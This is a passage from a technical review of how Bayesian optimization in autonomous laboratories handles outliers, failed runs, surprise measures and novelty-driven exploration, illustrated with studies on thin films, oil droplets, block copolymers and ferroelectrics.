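The next experiment depends on the acquisition function. Take the upper confidence bound, a common rule that scores each setting by its predicted mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and set the multiple to 2. Suppose the objective is to be maximized, and there is a distant, unexplored setting with a prediction of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, which scores 66. With the original model and fixed parameters, three different results lead to the following scores:

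| Result at the setting | Score there | Score at the neighbor | Score at the distant setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 69.2 | 66.8 | 66 |
| 50, but the liquid turned bright blue | 54.8 | 55.3 | 66 |
| 10 | 40.4 | 43.7 | 66 |

After the reading of 90, the algorithm repeats the same setting and ranks the neighbor next. After the reading of 10, it moves to the distant setting, and the model now predicts poor results for the whole neighborhood. The algorithm also abandons the blue liquid. Its reading matched the prediction, so the experiment only reduced the uncertainty, which left less reason to return.

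If the 90 was a glitch, repeat measurements will soon reveal it, because the algorithm keeps measuring there, whereas a glitch behind the 10 can go uncorrected for the rest of the campaign. If the low reading was real and had an interesting cause, that cause can go unexamined for just as long.

*Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) tested this weakness with a simulated adversary that was given the location of the optimum. The adversary replaced readings near the optimum with a fixed low value and readings far from it with a fixed high value, until it reached a limit equal to the cube root of the number of runs (four or five in 100). The standard search did worst of the methods compared. In another test, the algorithm tuned an image classifier while the computer occasionally crashed, and each crash was recorded as a score of −2. The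 crashes had nothing to do with the settings, but the standard search often avoided the best region because of them.

Expected improvement, the acquisition function in the earlier example, can behave differently after a false high reading. It compares every setting with the best reading so far, and a false 90 is far above every prediction. Nearly all scores then fall to about zero, and the most uncertain settings score highest. If the function instead compares settings with the highest prediction, the algorithm again favors the area around the unexpected reading.

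### Filtering and down-weighting outliers

Engineers who want a faster optimizer treat most odd readings as contamination. Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*, point out that a Gaussian process remembers every result, which makes it efficient with good data but means that it never forgets a bad reading. Their method filters the data before the standard model sees them:

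1. Wait for ten iterations, so that there is a reasonable model to judge by.
2. Every second iteration, fit a Gaussian process with Student-t noise to all the data.
3. Mark as outliers the points that fall in the extreme 5% tails of its predictions.
4. If more than half of the points are outliers, assume the filter has failed and keep everything.
5. Otherwise fit a standard Gaussian process to the remaining points and choose the next experiment with expected improvement.

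The filter rechecks every point each time it runs, so a result excluded as an outlier at iteration 12 can return to the model at iteration 30. *ODBO* (2022) applies the same idea to protein engineering, excluding outliers only from the current round's model.

Martinez-Cantin and colleagues tested the filter on random eight-dimensional functions in which 10% or 20% of the readings were false. The unfiltered search got stuck, while the filtered search did about as well as a search with no false readings and better than two methods that kept all the data and relied on heavy-tailed models alone. On clean data, the filtered search beat the standard search when tuning one neural network. *Filtering Outliers in Bayesian Optimization*, the workshop version of the work by Martinez-Cantin, Tee and colleagues, reports no such gain for a second network.

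In a simulation of a walking robot, the false readings were falls caused by obstacles that no walking style could have overcome. The filter also removed some valid readings, falls caused by bad settings, because they didn't fit a smooth surface. The search then did slightly better than one with no false readings at all. Discarding valid results can therefore make a filter appear to work better, at least when success is measured by the best value found.

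When the filter removes the latest result, the model loses its only information about that setting, and the acquisition function often selects the same experiment again. The paper describes this as a waste and gives it as one reason for running the filter less often. But a chemist would want an immediate repeat after a strange result, and a later section looks at repetition as a way to tell a fault from an effect. All the false readings in these tests looked like poor results. The filter removes extreme results in both directions, so it could also remove a surprisingly good one, and the tests don't show how often it would.

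Down-weighting is gentler than removal. Altamirano and colleagues give each reading a weight that shrinks as it departs from what the model expects, in a way that keeps the simple formulas of the standard Gaussian process. Ezzerg and colleagues added a plateau, so that readings within a distance $L$ of the expected value count in full. Beyond it, the model in effect multiplies the noise variance by

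$$1 + \frac{(|y - g(x)| - L)^2}{c^2}$$

where $g(x)$ is the expected value and $c$ sets how quickly trust falls off. With $L = 12$ and $c = 4$ in the earlier example, the model handles the reading of 90 as if the noise had a standard deviation of 28, and the prediction moves by about half a point.

Down-weighting suspect readings has been proved to keep converging on good settings even if a few readings are wrong by an unlimited amount, with essentially no drawback when all the readings are sound. Earlier guarantees had assumed a cap on the total error, which one large outlier could exceed. In the researchers' experiments, removing suspect readings sometimes beat down-weighting them when the false readings were extreme, but removal lost efficiency whenever it discarded an ordinary reading by mistake. On a simulated lunar lander with 36 parameters, their version of removal did worse than the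 standard search. They suspect that it mistook much of the ordinary data for outliers because there were so many dimensions.

Another recent method puts the heavy tails in the surrogate's predictions instead of the noise. Suwandi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates*, control the tails with a number $q$, where $q = 2$ gives the ordinary Gaussian process and smaller values give heavier tails. They tuned a simulated antenna array by its signal quality in decibels, both with clean data and with bursts of false readings:

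| Method (upper confidence bound) | Clean data | Corrupted data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Gaussian process | 7.71 | 6.96 |
| $q = 1.5$ | 7.88 | 8.02 |
| $q = 0.5$ | 6.79 | 7.01 |

Slightly heavier tails helped, while very heavy ones made the search use too many runs on exploration. With the same fitted parameters, this method still moves the prediction in the worked example to 64.4. At $q = 1.5$ the standard deviation is 2.8 rather than 2.4, but it would also be 2.8 after an unremarkable reading of 50. The method doesn't identify which reading was odd, but it keeps the search from settling too early on a false peak.

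Methods that estimate the contamination of each reading separately are more useful for anyone interested in the anomalies themselves. Ament, Santorella and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Gaussian Processes via Relevance Pursuit*, infer an individual noise level for each data point. BoTorch, a widely used software library for Bayesian optimization, includes the method and by default considers outlier fractions from zero to 100%. Majal and Chughtai (2026), in *Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling*, also model contamination observation by observation, and report accuracy that matches and sometimes beats other robust methods. The by-product is a list of the readings that the model found hardest to explain. The optimizer uses this list to ignore them, but a laboratory could just as easily send it to a chemist. (The next section covers formulas for ranking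 such readings by surprise.)

### Predicting where the data will be bad

Outlier filters work on the objective value, so they miss a strange spectrum that happens to give an ordinary value. Harris, Vasudevan and Liu (2024) address this in *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* by checking the raw data. For example, two of their light-emission spectra have their highest peaks at nearly the same wavelength, 415 and 418 nanometers, but one peak is lopsided and the other has a second peak on its shoulder, and these two features come from different physical processes.

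One approach adds a second Gaussian process that predicts data quality. After each run, the software scores how similar the new spectrum is to a reference spectrum with the expected shape. The second model learns how this score varies across the search space. Wherever it predicts a score below 0.3, the software sets the acquisition function to zero, so the optimizer can't sample there.

In a simulation with heavy noise in 30% of the search space, the standard search spent many of its 50 runs in the noisy region. The two-model version avoided that region and recovered the true parameters sooner. In an earlier film-growth campaign, the team's optimizer had wasted runs in a similar way, repeatedly making poor films in regions that had already produced them.

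This is risky because something new can also make a spectrum differ from the reference. Harris and colleagues list new physical phenomena, along with noise and outliers, among the reasons a spectrum may not suit the formula for the objective. The similarity score does not distinguish among these causes, and the second model then keeps the search out of the surrounding region too. An outlier filter at least lets the search return there.

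Harris and colleagues also tested a version that relies on an expert's ratings, for cases where nobody can say in advance what a good spectrum looks like. After every nine runs, the expert rated the nine new spectra from 1 to 10, and the search stayed where the predicted rating was above 3. To imitate unexpected results, the team randomly distorted the spectra between 0.3 and 0.6 on the search axis. The system identified the distorted region as 0.3 to 0.59, removed the data from it and stopped sampling there. This is good quality control, but in a real laboratory the distorted region might have been the one worth studying.

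They also replayed the film-growth campaign in simulation, using human ratings of 108 spectra and a model of the original results in place of new experiments. Choosing among 50,625 combinations of four growth settings, the two-model search built an accurate map of film quality within about 50 steps. The standard search, which always picked the most uncertain combination, barely improved over 200 steps and did worse than random sampling.

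The human version is better suited to discovery than the automatic one because Harris and colleagues let the expert rate spectra by interest as well as quality. If the expert gave a strange but promising spectrum a 10, its region would stay open to further measurement, and the same software would then steer toward the anomaly. But the rating depends heavily on the expert's instructions. An expert told to rate how well the peak-finding formula works should give that spectrum a low score.

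### Replacing failed runs with the worst value

Sometimes an experiment produces no value. Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy*, had this problem when growing thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. They were trying to minimize the Urbach energy, a measure of disorder that software calculates from how the film absorbs light. When a growth failed and gave no value, the algorithm entered the worst one measured so far.

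The substitution lets people set wide ranges without failures leaving gaps in the data. The team allowed temperatures from 30 to 700 °C, and the algorithm could learn from a failed growth to avoid similar settings. By run 56 of 66 it had reached 182 millielectronvolts, compared with a previous best of 280 for films made by this technique, and a repeat at the same settings gave 184. All 66 runs belonged to one campaign, which also used a method for escaping local optima, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the substitution.

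Ezzerg and colleagues improved their search with a robust method that largely ignored crashed runs, while the sputtering team improved theirs by counting failures as the worst results they had. Both choices make sense because the simulated crashes occurred regardless of the settings, whereas the failed growths were mostly due to settings far from the optimum. An algorithm can't distinguish these cases from a missing value alone, so people have to decide beforehand how it should treat failures.

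The settings cause an unexpected effect, so the algorithm shouldn't ignore it as random, but it isn't simply a bad result either. Once the algorithm has recorded it as the worst value measured so far, the Gaussian process treats that value like any other measurement, with the same noise level, and becomes more confident that the region is poor. The same failure can also get a worse score late in a campaign than early on, because the worst value so far may be lower by then.

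How much this could hide depends on which results count as failures. The review by Wakabayashi and Otsuka groups together peeling films, short-circuited devices, failed analyses and runs that did not produce the target phase (the intended crystal structure). A film that grew in an unknown structure would belong in that group. If the fitting software also could not fit its absorption curve, the optimizer would receive the same number as for a film that had peeled off.

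## Measuring how surprising a result is

A laboratory that wants to follow up odd results, instead of averaging them in or filtering them out, needs a rule for picking them. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise for research on how brains learn. Engineers most often use two of them, Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise. These often agree, but when a model is already very sure of its prediction, one can be high and the other low for the same unexpected result.

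### One reading under two formulas

Shannon surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the result beforehand:

$$S_{Shannon} = -\ln p(y \mid x)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A result with a probability of one half scores 0.7 nats, and a one-in-a-million result scores 13.8. For a continuous measurement, the formula uses the probability density instead. A Gaussian process predicts readings with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2 = \sigma^2 + \sigma_{noise}^2$, so the score becomes

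$$S_{Shannon} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2, \qquad z = \frac{y-\mu}{s}$$

In the earlier example, the surrogate predicted 50 ± 3 and the noise had a standard deviation of 4, so $s$ is 5 and the reading of 90 is eight standard deviations above the prediction. Its Shannon surprise is 2.5 + 32, or about 34.5 nats, compared with 2.5 nats for a reading of exactly 50.

Only the second term depends on the reading, so with a Gaussian process, Shannon surprise is in effect a test for outliers. The first term depends on the units. If the laboratory recorded percentages as fractions, every score would drop by 4.6 nats, which makes a fixed threshold in nats hard to interpret. Ahmed, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Futuristic Autonomous Experimentation*, avoid this by flagging results outside the model's 95% interval, which in the example runs from about 40 to about 60.

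Bayesian surprise measures how much the result changes the model. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the beliefs after and before the result:

$$S_{Bayes} = \int \pi_{after}(\theta)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{after}(\theta)}{\pi_{before}(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the true response at the measured setting. The reading of 90 moves the belief about $\theta$ from 50 ± 3 to 64.4 ± 2.4, and the divergence of the new belief from the old is 11.6 nats. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes the divergence in this direction. Ahmed and colleagues reverse it, which gives 18.1 nats for the same reading, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

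With fixed parameters, the integral reduces to

$$S_{Bayes} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[g z^2 - g - \ln(1-g)\right]$$

where $g$ is the weight that the model gives to the new reading. For a large surprise the first term dominates. Bayesian surprise is then roughly the outlier part of Shannon surprise multiplied by $g$, and $g$ shrinks as the model becomes more certain.

Suppose the laboratory had already taken another 176 readings at this setting, averaging 50. The prediction would now be 50 ± 0.3, and a reading of 90 would be ten standard deviations out:

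| Prediction before the reading | Weight $g$ | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise | Prediction afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 ± 3 | 0.36 | 34.5 | 11.6 | 64.4 |
| 50 ± 0.3 | 0.0056 | 52.0 | 0.3 | 50.2 |

The result is now even less likely than before, but it barely changes the well-trained model's predictions. Ahmed and colleagues count a result as a Bayesian surprise if it scores above 0.5 nats, which is about the score when a belief moves by one standard deviation. At ± 0.3, a reading would have to reach about 104 to pass. If the objective were a percentage yield, no possible result would pass. Ahmed and colleagues also refit the model's parameters before computing the score, but here refitting the noise would raise the score only slightly.

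### The dartboard and the J particle

Wang and colleagues object to Shannon surprise with the example of a dartboard on which darts land uniformly at random. If the board has 1,000 equal patches, every throw has a Shannon surprise of 6.9 nats, although someone who understands the board learns nothing from it. Ahmed and colleagues borrow a similar example about a parking lot. The chance that one particular car will park next to yours is tiny, but you aren't surprised to see it there because you had no expectation either way.

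In a laboratory, very noisy settings behave like the dartboard. With a predictive standard deviation of 5, ordinary readings score 3.0 nats on average, and with a standard deviation of 20 they score 4.4, even if the model describes the scatter perfectly. A program that ranked results by raw Shannon surprise would therefore tend to favor the noisiest settings. Residual information surprise corrects for this by subtracting the score of the most likely result. Every dart then scores zero, and the reading of 90 scores 32. Wang and colleagues object that only an all-knowing oracle could identify the most likely result. A laboratory could use the surrogate's prediction instead, but the score is again just the squared distance from that prediction.

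The corresponding objection to Bayesian surprise is that it can underrate a single important result. Wang and colleagues give the example of the J particle, discovered by Samuel Ting, which lived unusually long for a particle of its class. They argue that one such observation would barely have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise would have been low and it would have been treated as a mere anomaly. Ahmed and colleagues give an everyday example, a student with excellent grades who fails one test. Hardly anyone would then think the student is bad, so the Bayesian surprise is close to zero. Overturning that belief takes many more bad grades, and a laboratory may not be able to run the equivalent number of experiments.

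The J particle also suggests that Bayesian surprise can miss an important result partly because of what the belief is about. A physicist who sees a long-lived particle needn't revise the average lifetime of the known ones, because this one may be a new kind of particle. A surrogate model can revise only its estimates of the response, the noise and the length scale. If none of these should change much, Bayesian surprise will be small, however important the result is.

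### Comparison with a naive model

Two other measures avoid this fading by comparing the trained model with one fitted to almost no data. *Confidence-corrected surprise* is the divergence between the current belief and the belief of a naive learner given only a flat prior (no preference among values) and the new reading. In the example, the naive learner's estimate is 90 ± 4. The score is 50.1 nats when the trained model predicts 50 ± 3 and 52.1 nats when it predicts 50 ± 0.3, so it no longer collapses as the trained model gets more data.

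*Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) shows that the core of this measure is the sum of Shannon and Bayesian surprise, with the divergence taken in Ahmed's order. Here the sum is 34.5 + 18.1, or 52.6 nats. Subtracting the entropy of the current belief, a measure of its uncertainty, gives the 50.1. A confident model has low entropy, so its scores are higher even for dull results. For example, a reading of exactly 50 scores 0.1 nats at ± 3 but 2.1 at ± 0.3.

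*Bayes-factor surprise* is the probability of the result under the naive prior divided by its probability under the current belief. A value above 1 means that the model would have predicted the result better without any of its data. Modirshanechi and colleagues contrast this measure with a version of Shannon surprise that allows for the chance that the environment has suddenly changed. A higher probability under the naive prior lowers that Shannon surprise but raises Bayes-factor surprise, because the result is better evidence of a change.

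The measure also tells the model how to react. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, if the environment can change abruptly, the correct update is a mixture of the usual one and one that starts again from the prior. The weight on starting again is

$$\gamma = \frac{m S_{BF}}{1 + m S_{BF}}, \qquad m = \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the chance of a change before each observation. Take a chance of 1% and a naive prior of 50 ± 20. The reading of 90 then puts practically all the weight on a fresh start, and the prediction jumps to 88.5. That is the same answer as the model with a short length scale gave in the last section. But a fresh start is at least as good a response to a lamp that has begun to fail as it is to a new phenomenon.

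Both repairs depend on someone choosing the naive prior, which Wang and colleagues call challenging and subjective. For example, a reading of 65 is three standard deviations above the original prediction of 50 ± 3. Its Bayes factor is 17 if the naive prior is 50 ± 20, 2.2 if it is 50 ± 200, and 0.2 if it is 50 ± 2,000. The same reading can therefore count as evidence for or against a change, depending on how wide the naive prior is. For a whole surface of settings, someone also has to choose what the naive prior assumes about smoothness.

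### Checking a surprise with a second experiment

Ahmed and colleagues built one of the first policies that lets surprise decide the next experiment. They compare Shannon surprise to the puzzlement Alexander Fleming felt on finding mold where bacteria should have grown, and Bayesian surprise to the enlightenment that came later. Their policy can use either measure, and works like this:

1. Explore by running the candidate experiment farthest from all the earlier ones.
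2. If the result is unsurprising, add it to the model and keep exploring.
3. If it is surprising, run another experiment at very slightly different settings.
4. If the second result is surprising too, keep both, update the model, and go on sampling nearby until the results stop being surprising.
5. If the second result is ordinary, discard the first one as probably corrupted.

The policy is meant to map the whole response surface with few experiments. On five standard test functions, with 60 experiments each, its Shannon version predicted the surface more accurately than four common acquisition functions. Its lead was much smaller on data from a real grinding process.

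This is much better than averaging the odd reading in, because the laboratory runs another experiment to check whether the reading was real. But the fifth step risks losing a discovery. If the reading of 90 came from one of the isolated spikes that Schrier and colleagues describe, the shifted experiment could easily return 50, and the policy would then delete the 90 from the data. Repeating the experiment at exactly the same settings would be safer.

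### Surprise over a run of data

Wang and colleagues, who include one of the designers of the earlier policy, think that single results are the wrong thing to score. Their alternative, mutual information surprise, asks whether a run of new data has changed how well the settings predict the results. It uses the mutual information

$$I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the result and $H(y \mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the settings are known. For example, if the results are ten equally common digits and the settings determine them completely, the mutual information is 2.3 nats. If the digits are random, it is zero.

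The software estimates this quantity by sorting the data into bins and counting. The surprise is the change in the estimate when $m$ new results join the first $n$:

$$MIS = \hat{I}_{n+m} - \hat{I}_n$$

The estimate tends to drift upward as data accumulates, so Wang and colleagues derive a range in which the change should fall, with probability at least $1-\rho$, if the true mutual information is constant:

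$$\ln\frac{n+m}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{\sqrt{2m\ln(2/\rho)}\,\ln(n+m)}{n+m}$$

With 50 old results, 10 new ones and $\rho = 0.1$, the range is −0.35 to 0.71 nats. A test based on the best general bound for the estimate's standard deviation would allow about ±1.26 nats, so it would hardly ever trigger. The new range assumes that the old data is representative, the new run is much shorter than the old one, and there are far more possible settings and results than experiments. Wang and colleagues adjust the range's center when there are few possible results.

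They first tested the measure on a toy system whose output is the last digit of the input. Each test began with 100 samples from inputs between 0 and 30:

| What happened next | Mutual information surprise |
| --- | --- |
| Random inputs from 30 to 100, same rule | Stayed in range |
| The same input and output 100 times | Fell below the range |
| New inputs, but random digits as outputs | Fell below the range |
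| Inputs up to 500, all far from earlier ones | Rose above the range |
| Initial outputs random, new ones follow the rule | Rose above the range |
| New inputs produce outputs never seen before | Rose above the range |

Shannon and Bayesian surprise for single results mostly fluctuated erratically in these tests. Summing them over many results didn't help much, and the running total and the 20-step window for Bayesian surprise sometimes moved in opposite directions.

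A discovery and overly aggressive exploration both push the new measure above its range. To distinguish them, the reaction policy is based on which uncertainty changed most. If the change is mainly in the variety of settings, the policy is to explore more when there is too little variety and to check more near known points when there is too much.

If the change is mainly in $H(y \mid x)$, the relationship between settings and results may have shifted, and the policy forks the process. One branch keeps the old data, the other keeps the new data, and both continue sampling. The policy deletes whichever branch first triggers another surprise of this kind. If both trigger one at the same time, it deletes the branch with less data, which will often be the newer one. When it is unclear whether to adjust the sampling or fork, the policy chooses by a weighted coin toss.

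If the variety of results changes most, the policy does nothing. Wang and colleagues reason that the current sampling is already finding new things, so the policy need not interfere. That makes sense for keeping a model accurate, but it means that the pattern they label "novel discovery" leads to neither a follow-up experiment nor a message to a person.

The larger test was a simulated pollution map that changed over 450 time steps, with a new source appearing every 50. Ten mobile sensors took one reading each per step, and the software estimated the whole map from at most 200 stored readings. Wang and colleagues ran four sampling strategies with and without their policy, and also gave the plain strategies 25 readings per step and a larger memory. The numbers are mean squared errors:

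| Sampling strategy | Alone, 10 readings | With the policy, 10 readings | Alone, 25 readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise-reacting, Shannon | 6.64 | 1.60 | 6.23 |
| Surprise-reacting, Bayesian | 2.79 | 0.87 | 2.72 |
| Clustering and entropy | 2.02 | 1.53 | 1.89 |
| Disagreement among several models | 2.07 | 1.49 | 2.00 |

The policy cut the error by 24% to 76%, and taking more readings without it did not achieve the same result. On its own, the Shannon version of the surprise-reacting policy was the worst of the four, with more than three times the error of the two strategies that ignored surprise. It had done well on fixed surfaces, so reacting to individual surprises seems to work much less well when the system keeps changing.

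A second competing method discarded old data whenever the running total of Shannon surprise passed 2.3, and it did far worse than anything in the table. That isn't strong evidence for mutual information, because such a total can keep growing even when every result is ordinary. The errors also measure only the map's accuracy, not whether the policy would have helped anyone notice a new source appearing.

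The new measure cannot detect a single surprising result, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their bound doesn't work for one new result, so the policy starts with runs of two new results. They argue that nobody can tell whether one observation is informative or wrong without checking it. One of their lemmas implies that changing one of 52 results moves the estimate by at most 0.15 nats. The range for two new results after 50 old ones extends 0.26 nats either side of its center, so one strange result among otherwise typical data would stay inside it, however extreme.

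This makes the measure better suited to detecting drift and stalled progress than accidents. Shannon surprise would have flagged Plunkett and Rebok's one odd cylinder immediately if a model had been predicting the gas flow.

### Novelty scores

All the measures so far need a model of the objective or a count of its values, so they miss anything the objective leaves out. If the flask turns bright blue but gives the predicted value of 50, the Shannon surprise is 2.5 nats and the Bayesian surprise is 0.04, the lowest possible scores for that prediction. A novelty score can instead use the raw measurement, comparing a whole spectrum or curve with earlier ones.

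In *Beyond Optimization*, Bulanadi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) compared five such scores on 10,000 stored measurements of lead titanate. Lead titanate is ferroelectric, meaning it has a built-in electric polarization that a voltage can flip. Each measurement was a hysteresis loop, the curve that the material's response traces as the voltage goes up and back down. Regions of the sample polarized out of the surface gave strong signals, while regions polarized along it gave weak ones. The narrow walls between these regions were the rarest structure in the dataset.

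| Score | What makes a loop novel | What scored high | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to centroid | Far from the average loop | Out-of-plane regions | Rejected |
| One-class SVM | Outside a boundary around most of the data | Much the same | Rejected |
| Local outlier factor | In a sparser area than its neighbors | Only the walls | Too narrow for general exploration |
| Nearest neighbors | Far from the most similar loops | One out-of-plane region and the walls | Kept |
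| Isolation forest | Easy to separate with random cuts | Similar, with more weight on the walls | Kept |

Distance to centroid ranked the walls, the rarest structure, as the least novel. This can happen when a rare result lies close to the average. If a dataset has 50 readings of 10, 50 readings of 90 and a single reading of 50, the average is 50, so the only unusual reading has a distance of zero from it. Its nearest neighbor is 40 away, so a nearest-neighbor score ranks it as the most novel.

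Bulanadi and colleagues rejected distance to centroid and the one-class SVM for a different reason. Both gave moderate novelty scores to the in-plane regions, where the signal was weak compared with the noise. This is the dartboard problem again, because noisy curves differ from one another at random and can look unique without containing anything new.

Bulanadi and colleagues say that the choice of score should draw on knowledge of the material, and that the rejected scores might suit other systems. They could make this choice because they had all 10,000 loops and already knew what each region was. A laboratory studying an unfamiliar material has neither at the start. If its weak signals came from an unknown phase, rejecting the scores that picked them out would be a mistake. (The next section looks at experiments that these scores steered.)

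Some laboratories define surprise more loosely. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) told a language-model agent to look for unexpected crystal phases and for conductivities that differed from those of chemically similar samples. No single objective would capture both kinds of surprise, but people still chose which kinds the agent looked for.

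A score can show that a result is rare or that it would change the model, but not whether the result matters. A reading of 90 scores 34.5 nats whether it came from a mislabeled bottle or a new reaction. The first pulsar's signal took up half a centimeter of a 128-meter chart. A program that scored signals by how little of the chart they filled would have given it about 10 nats, and would have given half a centimeter of interference the same score. A program could also check whether a signal had appeared before in the same patch of sky, as Jocelyn Bell Burnell did from memory, but only after someone had decided that this was worth looking for.

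## Searching for variety instead of one best result

A novelty score can only rank results the laboratory has already produced, and an optimizer tends to produce fewer kinds of result as it approaches its best settings. Some researchers therefore use algorithms that choose experiments to produce as many different results as possible, or to map how the results vary, without favoring high yields over low ones. In the fermentation example, such an algorithm might return to a DNA design that killed the culture, as long as biomass was among the results it was set up to vary.

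### Aiming at random targets

Grizou, Points and fellow chemists at the University of Glasgow tested this idea with a robot that makes oil droplets, described in *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (2020). Droplets of mixed oils can swim, split and fuse in a dish of soapy, alkaline water, for reasons that chemists only partly understand. The researchers wanted to know what range of behavior was possible. For each recipe, a set of proportions for four oils, the robot mixed the oils, placed four droplets in a dish and filmed them for 90 seconds. Software then reduced the film to two numbers, the droplets' average speed and the average number of droplets, which goes up when they split. The researchers call the set of possible results the observation space.

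Their algorithm, random goal exploration, has no fixed objective. It works like this:

1. Pick a random target anywhere in the observation space, for example a speed of 8 millimeters per second and six droplets.
2. Fit a model to all the earlier experiments, so that it predicts speed and number from the recipe.
3. Search the model for the recipe that should come closest to the target.
4. Run that recipe and store the result, whether or not it hit the target.
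5. Drop the target and pick a new one.

Most recipes give droplets that hardly move, so picking recipes at random mostly repeats the same result. The algorithm instead picks targets at random, spread evenly over the range of results. Many of these targets are physically impossible, but trying to reach the distant ones still pushes the algorithm toward recipes at the edge of its existing data.

In three campaigns of 1,000 experiments per method at 27 °C, random goal exploration covered 73% of the observable behaviors, while random recipes covered 22%. Random goal exploration needed 128 experiments to match the variety that random recipes reached in 1,000.

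### The third repeat

The discovery came from an earlier set of campaigns. The researchers ran the algorithm three times on the same oils and expected about the same range of behavior each time, but in the third run no droplets moved faster than 5 millimeters per second.

They went through the possible causes, including the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software, and settled on the temperature of the room as the most likely. They couldn't check, because nobody had recorded or controlled it, either in these campaigns or in earlier published work on the same droplets. So they ran new campaigns at two known temperatures and counted the experiments in which the droplets moved faster than 3 millimeters per second:

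| Active experiments out of 1,000 | 22.6 °C | 27.0 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random goal exploration | 93 | 395 |
| Random recipes | 19 | 29 |

A 4.4 °C increase quadrupled the count for random goal exploration. The count for random recipes rose by about half, which was within the scatter of three repeats. This is probably because most random recipes produce no movement at either temperature, while the algorithm keeps testing recipes similar to the fast ones, where warmth matters most.

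Grizou and colleagues conclude that a random search could not have revealed the effect. That is a bit too strong, since more repeats might have confirmed the smaller difference, and running a single fast recipe at both temperatures would have shown it. But nobody had a reason to do either. The researchers suspected the room temperature because fast droplets were completely absent, and a drop from 29 active experiments to 19 would hardly have made them suspect it.

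The researchers recognized this anomaly, which the algorithm could not have done. The algorithm starts every campaign with no data, so in the third repeat it had no record of the first two and learned about a system with slower droplets. The result looked odd only when compared with the earlier campaigns, and only the researchers were making that comparison. They also had to run new experiments to make up for the missing temperature log. This is close to the "limited sloppiness" that Schrier and colleagues recommend, except that they would have wanted a complete record.

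The idea may not have been entirely new to the group. *Developmental robotics in a chemistry lab*, an earlier conference tutorial by Grizou, Points and Cronin, mentions that small changes in temperature can drastically affect the droplets, though the tutorial may itself have drawn on the odd repeat.

People designed all of the follow-up work. The temperature effect was reproducible enough for software to work out the room temperature from a film of the droplets, typically to within about 0.7 °C. In 15-minute runs of one recipe, the droplets sped up, slowed down and sped up again, passing through six stages of motion that came sooner in warmer rooms. Measurements of the water showed that one of the oils, pentanol, dissolves quickly during the first burst of speed. Further experiments linked the second burst to the chemical breakdown of another oil, diethyl phthalate.

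### Measuring where the model is least certain

An optimizer can also avoid searching for one best value by measuring wherever the surrogate model is most uncertain. In *Autonomous discovery of emergent morphologies in directed self-assembly of block copolymer blends* (2023), Doerk, Stein and colleagues started this way at Brookhaven National Laboratory, then switched to other rules during the run.

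A block copolymer is a chain of two different plastics joined end to end. In a thin film, these chains arrange themselves into patterns a few tens of nanometers across. The researchers blended one copolymer that forms cylinders with another that forms sheets, and spread the blend over a surface with chemical stripes to guide it. On one large sample, the stripe spacing varied from 30 to 130 nanometers in one direction and the stripe width varied in the other. The sample therefore already contained every pattern they would find, and the algorithm only chose where to point the X-ray beam next.

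The people supervising the run switched between three acquisition functions, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the surrogate's mean and standard deviation for the strength of the X-ray signal:

- **Uncertainty alone**, $\sigma^2$. This spreads measurements over the whole sample.
- **Uncertainty and signal**, $3\sigma + \mu\sigma$. This favors well-ordered regions, which scatter strongly. Since $\sigma$ multiplies everything, the score falls toward zero wherever the sample has been measured well, so the search doesn't get stuck on a bright spot.
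- **Differences between directions.** This favors places where the predicted signals at three angles differ most, because different patterns scatter X-rays in different directions.

When the model's parameters are fixed, the rule based on uncertainty alone does not use the readings. The other two rules do, and the rule based on differences between directions also reflects what the experimenters had decided would be interesting.

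The finished map had two bright bands, one where the stripe spacing roughly matched the blend's natural spacing of 54 nanometers and another at about twice that. An expert would have predicted both. But the bands were brightest at spacings about 4% smaller than expected, and brightness depended strongly on stripe width in the wider band but not in the narrower one. These oddities led the researchers to look at chosen areas with an electron microscope, and they found three patterns that, as far as they knew, nobody had seen before: alternating lines of two kinds, a skewed two-layer structure, and a "ladder" with rails along the stripes and rungs across them.

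According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *AI Discovers New Nanostructures*, the algorithm identified the three key areas and the researchers imaged them. The algorithm produced a map in which the unusual regions stood out. The researchers knew what the map should have looked like, chose where to use the microscope and recognized the patterns as new.

The experiment took about six hours, and the researchers estimate that traditional methods would have taken about a month. Much of the time saved came from the instrument, since an X-ray measurement took 2 seconds and an electron microscope image takes about 90. In simulated tests, the algorithm also built an accurate map with fewer measurements than a regular grid. But the group was probably able to find the ladder because it searched a wider range of spacings than in its earlier study of the same blend. In that study, it had stayed close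 to the blend's natural spacing because imaging by hand was so slow, and the ladder forms mostly at around twice that spacing.

### Making novelty the objective

Random targets are practical when a result is two numbers, but less so when it is a curve. For curves, a laboratory can use ordinary Bayesian optimization with the novelty score as its objective. Bulanadi and colleagues did this with nearest neighbors and isolation forest, the two scores they had kept from their comparison on lead titanate.

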